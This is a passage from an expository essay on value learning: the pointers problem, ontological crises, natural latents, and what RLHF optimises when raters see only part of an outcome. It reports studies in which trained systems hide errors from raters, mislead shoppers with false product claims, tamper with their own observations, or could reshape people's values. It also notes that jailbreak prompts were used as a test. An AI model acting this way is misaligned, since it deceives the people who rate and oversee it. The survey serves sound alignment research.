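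A machine that maximises $J_2$ grouts the cracks, because Ruth knows that paint would not repair them. The objective works well only if Ruth can work out the consequences of each action, her model of dams is accurate, and that model can represent the action at all. Wentworth notes that even the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's picture of the world. Ruth understands what drilling is, but is wrong about its effects. By the machine's estimate, her mistake leaves the dam with a 60% chance of being sound instead of the 95% it could have had.

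A machine that maximises $J_3$ drills the drains. It can do this even if Ruth doesn't understand engineering, but it needs $\phi$, and finding $\phi$ is the pointers problem. If its designers defined a sound dam as one with no visible cracks, it would paint over the cracks and be almost certain it had succeeded. The machine's model also has to be right. If the machine has misread the water pressure, heeding Ruth's caution about drilling might have saved the dam.

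A machine couldn't learn from Ruth's own choices whether she cares about the dam or about her estimate of it. Suppose her utility were her estimate, $P_R(S=1 \mid o, b)$, instead of $S$, where $b$ is whatever she has done. Averaged over everything she might see, this estimate equals the probability she gave before looking. Each of her actions therefore has the same expected utility under either utility function, and she behaves the same way. For example, she wouldn't paint over the cracks, because she would know she had done it. The best action depends on which utility function she has only when somebody else can paint the dam without telling her.

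### Agents that alter their own inputs

Theorists studying idealised agents had described a version of the painted dam before Wentworth wrote about it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave four such agents access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They modelled the agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience and so could never run on a real computer.

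One of the four agents maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects to earn honestly if there is one. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least $p$. If it doesn't, it can expect at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. It therefore uses the box once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

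If it expects to earn an average of 0.5 honestly, it only needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box. One pursues a goal defined by its observations, and can produce those observations faster with the box than by reaching the goal. The other tries to predict its observations, and can use the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use, since it learns little from a sequence it wrote itself. They call most of these results "statements", support them with "arguments", and don't claim full proofs.

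These agents deceive themselves, while the machine that paints the dam deceives Ruth. Each objective depends on what somebody observes, so a system can achieve it just by controlling those observations.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should instead calculate its utility in two steps. It first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, $h$. It then works out how good the modelled world is:

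$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

where $q$ is the model and $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states. Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from this that they were reasonably happy. He had no wish to be fooled about them, because he would then be worse at looking after them.

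Hibbard tested the proposal on a small artificial world with three variables, each either true or false. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. The variables follow a regular cycle, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips. An agent that stopped looking would gradually lose track of the hidden variable, since after 69 steps there is an even chance that at least one flip has occurred. Hibbard proved that the agent, once it has learned the right model, does not overwrite its observations because it needs them to guess well.

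The proof covers only one example of this kind of agent. Hibbard adds that in a world without random flips, an agent with a perfect model would have no reason to keep looking. An agent with a sound objective can still do harm if its model is poor. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

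Another difficulty is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In Hibbard's approach, they describe the thing they care about and rely on the agent to find a match in its model. In the small world, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits exactly one variable. In other worlds it might fit none or several. Hibbard thinks people know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions, such as one that gives utility 1 when a certain John Smith is healthy. This may be true for John Smith's health, but it is less plausible for concepts that a better theory might abandon.

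*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rigorously defines a broad class of utility functions for agents like AIXI, including several earlier proposals as special cases. But designers using such a definition still have to specify which variable stands for John Smith.

### When a better theory lacks the concept

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to a goal when an agent replaces the model in which its designers wrote it. An ontology, in this sense, is the set of things and states that a model contains. One of his examples is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them. De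 Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan until it knows what its goal means in the new model.

An agent whose goal concerned only its own observations would avoid the crisis, since a new theory doesn't change which observations are possible. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what happens in the world. Such an agent could also achieve its goal by manipulating its own observations, as the agents in Ring and Orseau's work do.

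He proposes a map $\phi$ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent then values a new state $s$ at the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

To choose the map, a program also looks for a second map from the old model to the new. It searches for a pair with which each model most closely reproduces the other's predictions about what actions do and what the agent will see.

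De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can tell when it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The best map from ten runs matched the new right end with the old right end, so the agent would go where most people would expect. The map divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares.

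This division makes no difference to an agent that wants to reach the end. But if its goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. An agent that wanted to stand exactly one step from the wall would give the middle square a utility of 0. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the agent's reason for wanting to stand there can't affect it.

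He describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The search also returns the best map it finds even when that map is poor. If one model contained ghosts and the other didn't, the search would still match the happy ghosts to something in the other model.

### Building the translation in advance

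Wentworth's problem has the same form as de Blanc's, except that the two models belong to a person and a machine. Researchers have therefore tried to say when a translation exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear translation between two ontologies $\hat\lambda$ and $\lambda$ as a linear function $\Psi$ for which

$$\Psi \circ \hat\lambda = \lambda.$$

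$\Psi$ translates a situation's description in the first ontology into its description in the second. Suppose Ruth's rating of a dam's strength is always a weighted sum of the machine's figures for concrete and water pressure. Then $\Psi$ exists and consists of the weights. If she gives different ratings to two dams with the same figures, no translation of any kind exists, because the machine's description leaves out something she uses.

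A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggested specifying the translation before any learning. On this view, a person has a prior over many world models rather than a single one. The person starts with a rough outline of the world, in which dams are classed as sound or unsound without any description of how they work. Each detailed theory $T$ has its own map $\iota_T$ from its states to the outline, and the reward for a state $s$ is $r(\iota_T(s))$. Sound dams could then be identified under either an engineer's theory or Ruth's folk theory, and the reward would still be defined after a switch from one to the other.

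The drawback is that the outline can never change. The prior excludes any theory that doesn't fit the outline, so the crisis returns if the outline turns out to be wrong. The reviewer also leaves open what a learner could achieve when two theories predict the same observations but differ about the hidden things that matter.

### Concepts that people and machines share

Translation would be easier if people and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, think they largely do. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concepts the words could refer to. Researchers have also found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

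Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. Suppose Ruth and a machine make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the two parts, so anyone who knew its value could learn nothing more about $X_2$ by looking at $X_1$. This property is called mediation. Ruth's latent is "natural" if it also has redundancy, meaning that its value can be worked out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone.

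The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is a good example. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas. Once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

If Ruth's latent is natural, the machine's latent determines it, however strange the machine's other concepts are. Each part of the world carries the information in her latent, so any variable that explains the whole connection between the parts must carry it too. Conversely, Ruth can be sure of a translation only if her concept can be recovered from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, because each trivially explains the connection and the machine might use either as its latent.

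The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The side that came up more often in one batch probably did so in the other. Knowing the more common side in one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the first batch.

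Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. The redundancy condition makes them scarce among unseen things. An unsound dam may leak in one place and shift in another, so its condition could be close to a natural latent. But the missing plaque on the spacecraft leaves hardly any traces, and the happiness of ghosts leaves none. The theorem is most useful for things that show up in many observations, where people and machines already share plenty of evidence.

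It also shows only that the information is present. Wentworth and Lorell say that people and machines would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Advanced machines may well have learned what "a sound dam" means from reading so much English. But a machine trained to earn Ruth's approval could understand her perfectly and still paint the dam, because its objective rewards her approval. Its designers have to find the concept of a sound dam inside the machine, or refer to it some other way, and make the objective depend on it.

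### Whose decision the translation is

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, argues that looking for the most faithful translation is nearly the right approach, but not quite. His example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. Suppose people could think of it only as one condition, and asked a machine that tracked only the symptoms to get rid of it. The machine shouldn't try to convince them that depression is cured, and it shouldn't adopt their cruder model either, because that would make it worse at helping.

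Demski has two objections to translation. The first is that there may be no good translation, in which case the machine should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. A defender of translation could answer this by having the program report an error when no map fits well. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the people who want help have little reason to accept whatever map fits best, since the fit doesn't depend on what they care about.

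Demski suggests that a machine should use models that people believe track the things they care about. People should expect the machine's estimates to follow the truth, but those estimates need not agree with their own, since the machine could produce agreement by fooling them. People often trust someone else's judgment over their own in this way. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has trained in philosophy and won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most of us would trust this person's diagnosis over our own, even if we couldn't follow the theory.

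The same thing could happen with the dam. Suppose Ruth has seen the machine's record on other dams, and believes that a dam turns out to be sound 90% of the time when the machine gives its repair a 95% chance, and 60% of the time when it gives a 60% chance. Once she hears its estimates, her expectation for the drains rises from 0.20 to 0.90, and her expectation for grouting falls to 0.60. The second objective then picks the same action as the third, without anyone having to write down $\phi$.

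The reviewer of Wentworth's post agrees that a machine should use a person's prior beliefs as well as their utility function, because otherwise the person could have no confidence in its plans. The reviewer argues that a machine with Ruth's prior beliefs and goals could still do better than Ruth, because it has other sources of information and other ways to act, including a computer it can program. For example, it could start with her beliefs about dams and still come to favour the drains after measuring the water pressure.

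Demski's suggestion depends on people trusting the right machines. Ruth can be wrong about a machine's record, just as she can be wrong about a dam, and a machine that gained from her trust would have a reason to falsify its record. Demski points out that people can examine a machine's design as well as its results, but this protects them only if they understand the design.

He also warns of what he calls the hard problem of wireheading. The word comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. In the easy problem, a machine takes control of its own reward, which designers can prevent by having it judge its plans with a utility function. In the hard problem, the machine changes people's values so that they are easier to satisfy. If a machine was unsure what Ruth wanted, it might be easier for it to talk her out of caring about dams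 than to repair one. It would have less reason to change her values if it served only the preferences she has now, but then it would also ignore her if she changed her mind for good reasons.

Wentworth's ghosts seem at first to pose no problem, because if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy and the machine has nothing to do for them. Demski therefore describes a harder case, a society in which nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors and gives this as the reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. Its members then learn that there are no ghosts.

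If a machine could predict how believers in ghosts would revise their values, it could act on the revised ones. But Demski supposes that the believers don't trust their first reaction. They might drop the ghosts from their explanations and keep everything else. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts, and be left with pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might keep some of these values and decide that the belief in ghosts had distorted others. The facts about ghosts are the same in all three cases, so the machine can't determine which values to serve by making its model more accurate.

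Most people's values probably depend less on a single belief than this. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will usually go on protecting their family. But a machine still has to interpret smaller acts, such as a woman lighting incense for her grandmother's ghost. She may also like the smell or want to do as her neighbours do, and she may not know which of these reasons would remain if she stopped believing in ghosts.

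*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (Jozdien, 2024) gives a case in which the helper knows more than the person asking. An eighteenth-century altruist is deciding whether to eat meat and asks you whether animals have souls. You could explain that souls aren't what matters and go on to theories of welfare and moral status, but the altruist might leave before you finish. Just saying "no" might be accurate, but the altruist could take it as permission to ignore animal suffering. If you just said "yes", the altruist would take the suffering seriously, but you would have confirmed a belief you think is false. On Demski's view, the right answer depends on what the altruist would want "soul" to mean after thinking it over, and whoever helps with the thinking can influence the result.

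## What feedback teaches when raters cannot see the whole outcome

Ruth saw only a photograph of the dam, so a machine that maximised her estimate of the dam's soundness painted over the cracks. RLHF gives a machine much the same objective whenever raters see only part of what it has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes an early experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, and the raters approved. Chatbots create more opportunities for such mistakes because they search the web and run programs, and the person who clicks the thumbs-up button usually sees none of that work.

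### What the reward model fits

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF optimises in this situation. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part of it she sees. From what she sees she forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each course of events $s'$. The value she expects is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

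When she compares two cases, she can only compare these expected values. Under the softmax rule, she prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability

$$P(s_1 \succ s_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G_{\text{obs}}(s_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(s_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better one. An ordinary reward model ignores the fact that she saw only part of what happened. It explains the same choices with a score $r$, using $\sigma(\beta\,[r(s_1) - r(s_2)])$. Since $\sigma$ always increases, the two formulas give the same probability only if the differences inside them are equal. This holds for every pair of cases, so

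$$r(s) = G_{\text{obs}}(s) + \text{constant}.$$

The reward model therefore learns the value that the rater believes the machine achieved. More ratings don't correct this, because they only bring $r$ closer to $G_{\text{obs}}$. The derivation assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that she calculates expected values exactly, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues think the second assumption is optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

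### Looking better than the truth, and paying too much to look good

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of what a policy $\pi$ does, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that raters believe it achieves. Raters overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. If $\bar E^+$ is the average overestimate and $\bar E^-$ the average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

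When RLHF selects a policy that is worse than the truly best one, the selected policy looks at least as good to raters. They must therefore rate it more favorably, relative to its true value, than they rate the best policy. This can happen in only two ways, and a policy can show both. If raters overestimate the selected policy more, Lang and colleagues call the fault **deceptive inflation**. If raters underestimate it less, but its true value is also lower, they call the fault **overjustification**. Neither fault requires the machine to intend anything.

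In one example, an assistant that installs software has already installed a graphics driver and can now stop or try to install a second package. The rater sees only a log. The outcome is worth 1 to her if the assistant stops, 11 if the second package works, −4 if it fails and the log shows the error, and −5 if it fails and the assistant has hidden the error. When the log contains nothing about the second package, she can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure.

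Suppose the installation works half the time, and she gives a silent log a 50% chance of hiding a failure. She then values a silent log at −2, higher than a visible error at −4. If instead the installation works only 10% of the time and she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, she values it at −4.4.

| What the assistant does | True value, 50% case | Value the rater expects, 50% case | True value, 10% case | Value the rater expects, 10% case |
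|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the best policy is to attempt the installation and log any error, but RLHF selects a policy that hides errors. In the 10% case, the assistant should stop, but RLHF makes it attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to this rater than silence. Lang and colleagues trained a simulated assistant on ratings from a simulated rater, and it made both mistakes.

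Making raters more suspicious is therefore not a general solution. In this example the assistant stops hiding errors once the rater's suspicion exceeds five-sixths, but the same suspicion penalises an assistant that was right to stop. Too much trust also causes problems. In another of the paper's examples, silence can mean that the installation succeeded. A rater who is 90% sure of this teaches the assistant to skip the installation, while one who is only 10% sure teaches it to print long logs that she doesn't want to read. The paper compares printing these logs to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

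These errors depend on the rater not knowing how the assistant behaves. Lang and colleagues prove that if she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. But training changes the policy, so a level of suspicion that was accurate at first can become inaccurate.

The rater can't always solve the problem by rating more cleverly. Suppose a real repair to Ruth's dam usually makes its face smooth but occasionally fails and leaves the cracks showing, while paint always hides them. If Ruth favours smooth faces, the machine will paint, because paint produces them more reliably. If she favours cracked faces, it will leave the dam alone. If she rates both equally, it has no reason to choose the repair. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that sometimes no pattern of ratings can make the best action optimal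 for the machine.

### Correcting for what raters believe

A learner could do better if it knew what the rater believed when she gave each rating. It could then look for a value function $G$ that explains her choices through her beliefs. Lang and colleagues give the exact condition for this to succeed. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that turns true values into the values she expects, and let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up the rewards in a sequence of events. Her choices determine $G$, up to a constant, only if

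$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

The left side contains every change to $G$ that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under each of her beliefs. If it contains a nonzero change, she would give the same ratings with or without that change, so the learner can't tell which version of $G$ is true.

In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. A learner can therefore infer from the ratings only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. It could assign a very high value to success with errors hidden and a very low value to success with errors logged, and still fit every rating. An assistant trained on those values would hide errors, even though the learner had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

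Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their software examples in which ordinary RLHF failed. It led to the best policy in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck because the ratings left the rater's values ambiguous. They also proved that when the condition holds, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. When it doesn't hold, the correction can backfire, because some of the functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

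Nobody forms beliefs about every step that a complicated program takes. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré therefore proposed in 2025 to model what raters believe about a few **features** that matter to them. Write $\lambda_i(s)$ for how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $\epsilon_i(o)$ for how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $R_i$ for how much she likes it. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i(s)\,R_i, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i.$$

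A variation on one of Lang and Forré's examples shows how it helps to know what a rater noticed. A rater judges two computer programs that both work and both have a security hole. She misses the hole in the first program and rates that program 2, but notices the hole in the second and rates that program −3. A learner that knows what she noticed can infer that a working program is worth 2 to her and a hole −5. It can then correct the first rating to −3. But if she had never noticed a hole in any program, her ratings would fit any value for holes, including a positive one. In general, the ratings are sufficient if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations that she believed she saw. Raters can therefore make mistakes, as long as they recognise each important feature often enough.

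Ratings alone can't show what the rater noticed. She might rate an insecure program highly because she missed the security hole or because she doesn't mind it. Mindermann and Armstrong's result that behavior alone can't separate wants from biases applies here in a new form. Lang and Forré propose using a large pretrained model to represent both the actual features of an outcome and the features the rater believes it has. The model wouldn't have to share the rater's concepts, provided that a linear function could translate its features and beliefs into hers. But a more flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity as an exact one, so it may need more ratings. They report no experiments on this proposal.

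### When the learner sees less than the rater

A reward model can also lack information that raters have. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. They generated preferences from a known true reward, so the labels reflected whether food reached the mouth. They then fitted reward models with and without information about the food to these preferences, and trained a policy on each.

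| Reward used to train the policy | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Learned, with every relevant feature visible | 97.3% |
| Learned, with the food not visible | 4.0% |
| True reward, with the food not visible | 99.0% |

The last row shows that the fault lay in reward learning. A robot can learn to feed someone without seeing the food if each attempt is scored accurately. The true reward provided accurate scores because the simulator calculated it from the food's actual position. The learned reward had no access to that position, so it was based on visible features that had correlated with success in the training data. It put extra weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth, and on a joint angle and arm movements that had no bearing on the true reward. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food.

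In another run, the feeding robot succeeded only 60.3% of the time, even though its reward model was trained on more than 52,000 comparisons with every relevant feature visible. Almost all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned that moving further in that direction was better, even past the person's head. It still predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, so high accuracy on such a test is weak evidence of what a policy will do when it maximises the reward. The study used small networks in a simulator and is now several years old, but RLHF developers still face the problem it demonstrated, which is that preferences can depend on facts the reward model never receives.

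With language models, one such fact is who gave the rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term **hidden context** for anything that affects ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. When developers pool everyone's ratings, RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less.

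Suppose that 80% of users are well-off and lose 1 from reading about the grant, while the others gain 20. The average effect is a gain of $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, and a comparison doesn't show how much anybody gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual method ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

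$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b),$$

where $A$ is the set of possible responses. They also prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses by average utility when comparisons are its only evidence. The Borda count sometimes gives the same ranking, for example when the hidden context adds the same ordinary kind of random noise to every response. It goes wrong when a few people care much more than everyone else. It also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone whose favourite answer has one strong rival can help the favourite by always marking the rival down, even against answers that are worse.

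Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In its simplest form, the model estimates a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ suggests that something hidden affects how people rate the response. Another version, called categorical, estimates a probability for each of several fixed scores.

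Siththaranjan and colleagues tried both on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained the reward models without data on which criterion each rater had used. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model and training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
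|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, scored by its low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response near the bottom of its estimated range reduced jailbreaks, but estimating the range alone did not. This scoring penalises responses that raters with different instructions would judge differently. The method also detected the mixture of instructions. In the simpler version, observed features explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate sets. These results concern reward models, which the researchers did not use to train a chatbot.

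The same caution would not help the low-income students. Even if the method recovered everyone's values exactly, the low estimate for mentioning the grant would be −1 and leaving it out would score 0, so a cautious chatbot would still leave it out. The method could, however, show developers that the grant divides their users, so that they look into why. In his talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) describes this kind of detection as the method's main use.

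### Approval and outcomes in language models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared language models before and after RLHF, which rewards approval. Afterwards, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the models also used more misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. The paper compared approval with what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how much harm the language did.

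In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also measured outcomes. Their chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see what each of three products offers, but the shopper has to ask. The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the maximum utility is 1.

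Researchers trained some chatbots on ratings that users gave at the end of the conversation. As training went on, users' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a shopper choosing among three televisions that two had 8K resolution, when none did. A rater who hasn't yet seen the product has to predict how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot can raise her rating by making her too optimistic.

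Liang and colleagues propose "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", in which a language model simulates what the shopper buys and whether it meets the requirement, and the rater sees this before giving a rating. The simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's description of the product, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. They argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes. Such mistakes don't bring back the incentive to exaggerate, but a chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will go well.

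The training ratings came from a language model standing in for people. The researchers then recruited 200 people to each shop with one of two finished chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who bought a product could return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
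| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done.

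This is good evidence that approval can diverge from outcomes, and that showing raters the outcome helps. But hindsight was easy in this test because the researchers told each participant what to want, and a single fact about the product settled whether the purchase had gone well. Advice about a career or a medical treatment may take years to succeed or fail, and a simulator would have to predict what happens over that time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for such cases.

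### People who are absent from the rating

The shopping experiment measured outcomes only for the shopper. Many answers also affect people who never see them, such as the tenant who receives a letter that a chatbot wrote for a landlord. Lang and colleagues' result implies that these people influence the reward model only through what the rater believes about them. If she has a caring factor $C$ for someone else, the fitted reward is

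$$r(s) = \mathbb{E}_B[w_{\text{own}} \mid O(s)] + C\,\mathbb{E}_B[w_{\text{other}} \mid O(s)] + \text{constant},$$

where $w_{\text{own}}$ and $w_{\text{other}}$ are the two people's well-being. If nothing she sees changes her beliefs about the other person, the second term is the same for every answer. Training then ignores that person completely, however much she cares.

Suppose an assistant can book Ruth an open hospital appointment on Friday, worth 3 to her. It can also get her one on Tuesday, worth 4, by having the clinic move another patient, who loses 5. Ruth's caring factor for the patient is 0.5, so with full information she would value Tuesday at $4 - 0.5 \times 5 = 1.5$ and choose Friday. But she sees only a confirmation, and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody lost a place. She therefore values Tuesday at $4 - 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 5 = 3.75$ and rates it above Friday, which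 teaches the assistant to move other patients.

A hindsight rating would not change this if the simulation showed only Ruth's treatment, which does happen on Tuesday. The designers would also have to simulate the other patient, so they would need to think of that patient in advance. Offering Ruth a link to the details might not be enough either, since Dana, Weber and Kuang found that many people would rather not know. Modelling her beliefs could help, but only if she had noticed and rated such harm in other cases.

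Even a rater who sees the whole outcome may care too little about others. With a caring factor of 0.1, Ruth would value Tuesday at 3.5 and approve of it, knowing what had happened. Adding the displaced patients to the pool of raters would give them a vote, but if nine people get earlier appointments for every one who loses badly, the nine will win most comparisons. A designer who wants the patient's loss to count in full has to put it into the objective directly, because however much Ruth sees, her ratings will only give the loss as much weight as she does.

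## Finding out what people want where their choices reveal nothing

People care about some things that no rating, purchase or vote of theirs will ever affect, and a machine that learns from choices has no evidence of what they want in those cases. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who wants people she will never meet to be happy, but who may never do anything that makes a noticeable difference to them.

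Suppose Ruth's utility is $U = u(x) + v(z)$, where $x$ covers everything her actions can influence and $z$ is the happiness of strangers she can't influence at all. If she takes action $a$, her expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[u(x) \mid a] + \mathbb{E}[v(z)].$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it cancels whenever she compares two of them. She would behave the same way if she cared nothing for the strangers, or if she wanted them to be miserable. This is true even if she is perfectly rational and the learner knows all her beliefs, so a better model of human bias would not help. The exception is when the two parts of her utility interact. For example, if she enjoyed feasts less when she thought the strangers were hungry, her menus would be some evidence that she cared.

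Her preference matters in practice because a machine may be able to do things she can't. A system that plans shipping or farming for a whole region could change the lives of millions of people she will never meet, and nothing in her past behaviour would show how she wanted it to treat them.

### Existence value

Economists ran into a similar problem when they had to value wilderness. In the 1950s, an economist assessing a proposed dam would count the electricity, flood control and navigation it would provide. John Krutilla did this in a 1958 book on river development, and treated the wish to keep a canyon wild as separate from economic efficiency. He changed his mind in a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered" (Banzhaf 2016 tells its history in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*). He argued that for many people the survival of a unique landscape was "a significant part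 of the real income", so a dam that destroyed it had a cost. He had in mind people who feel poorer when a species dies out, whether or not they would ever have seen it. Economists came to call the value such people place on a species or landscape **existence value**. Resources' *Celebrating John Krutilla* gives the example of people who value a clear view over the Grand Canyon but may never go there.

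Visitors to a canyon reveal some of its value to them by what they spend on the trip, but people who stay at home leave no such record. They may donate, but donations are a poor measure, because people benefit from a forest's survival whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose it would take $1 million to save Ruth's forest, each dollar raises its chance of survival by one in a million, and its survival is worth $50 to her. If she gives $50, she improves its chances by 0.005%, which is worth a quarter of a cent to her. If she gives anyway, she probably has other motives, such as warm glow, so her gift could be much more or much less than the forest is worth to her.

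Krutilla also pointed out that wrongly damming a valley is a more serious mistake than wrongly leaving it alone, because a government can still build the dam later but can't bring back a flooded valley. Similarly, a machine that is unsure of people's existence values has a reason to put off actions it can't undo.

### Working out one value from another

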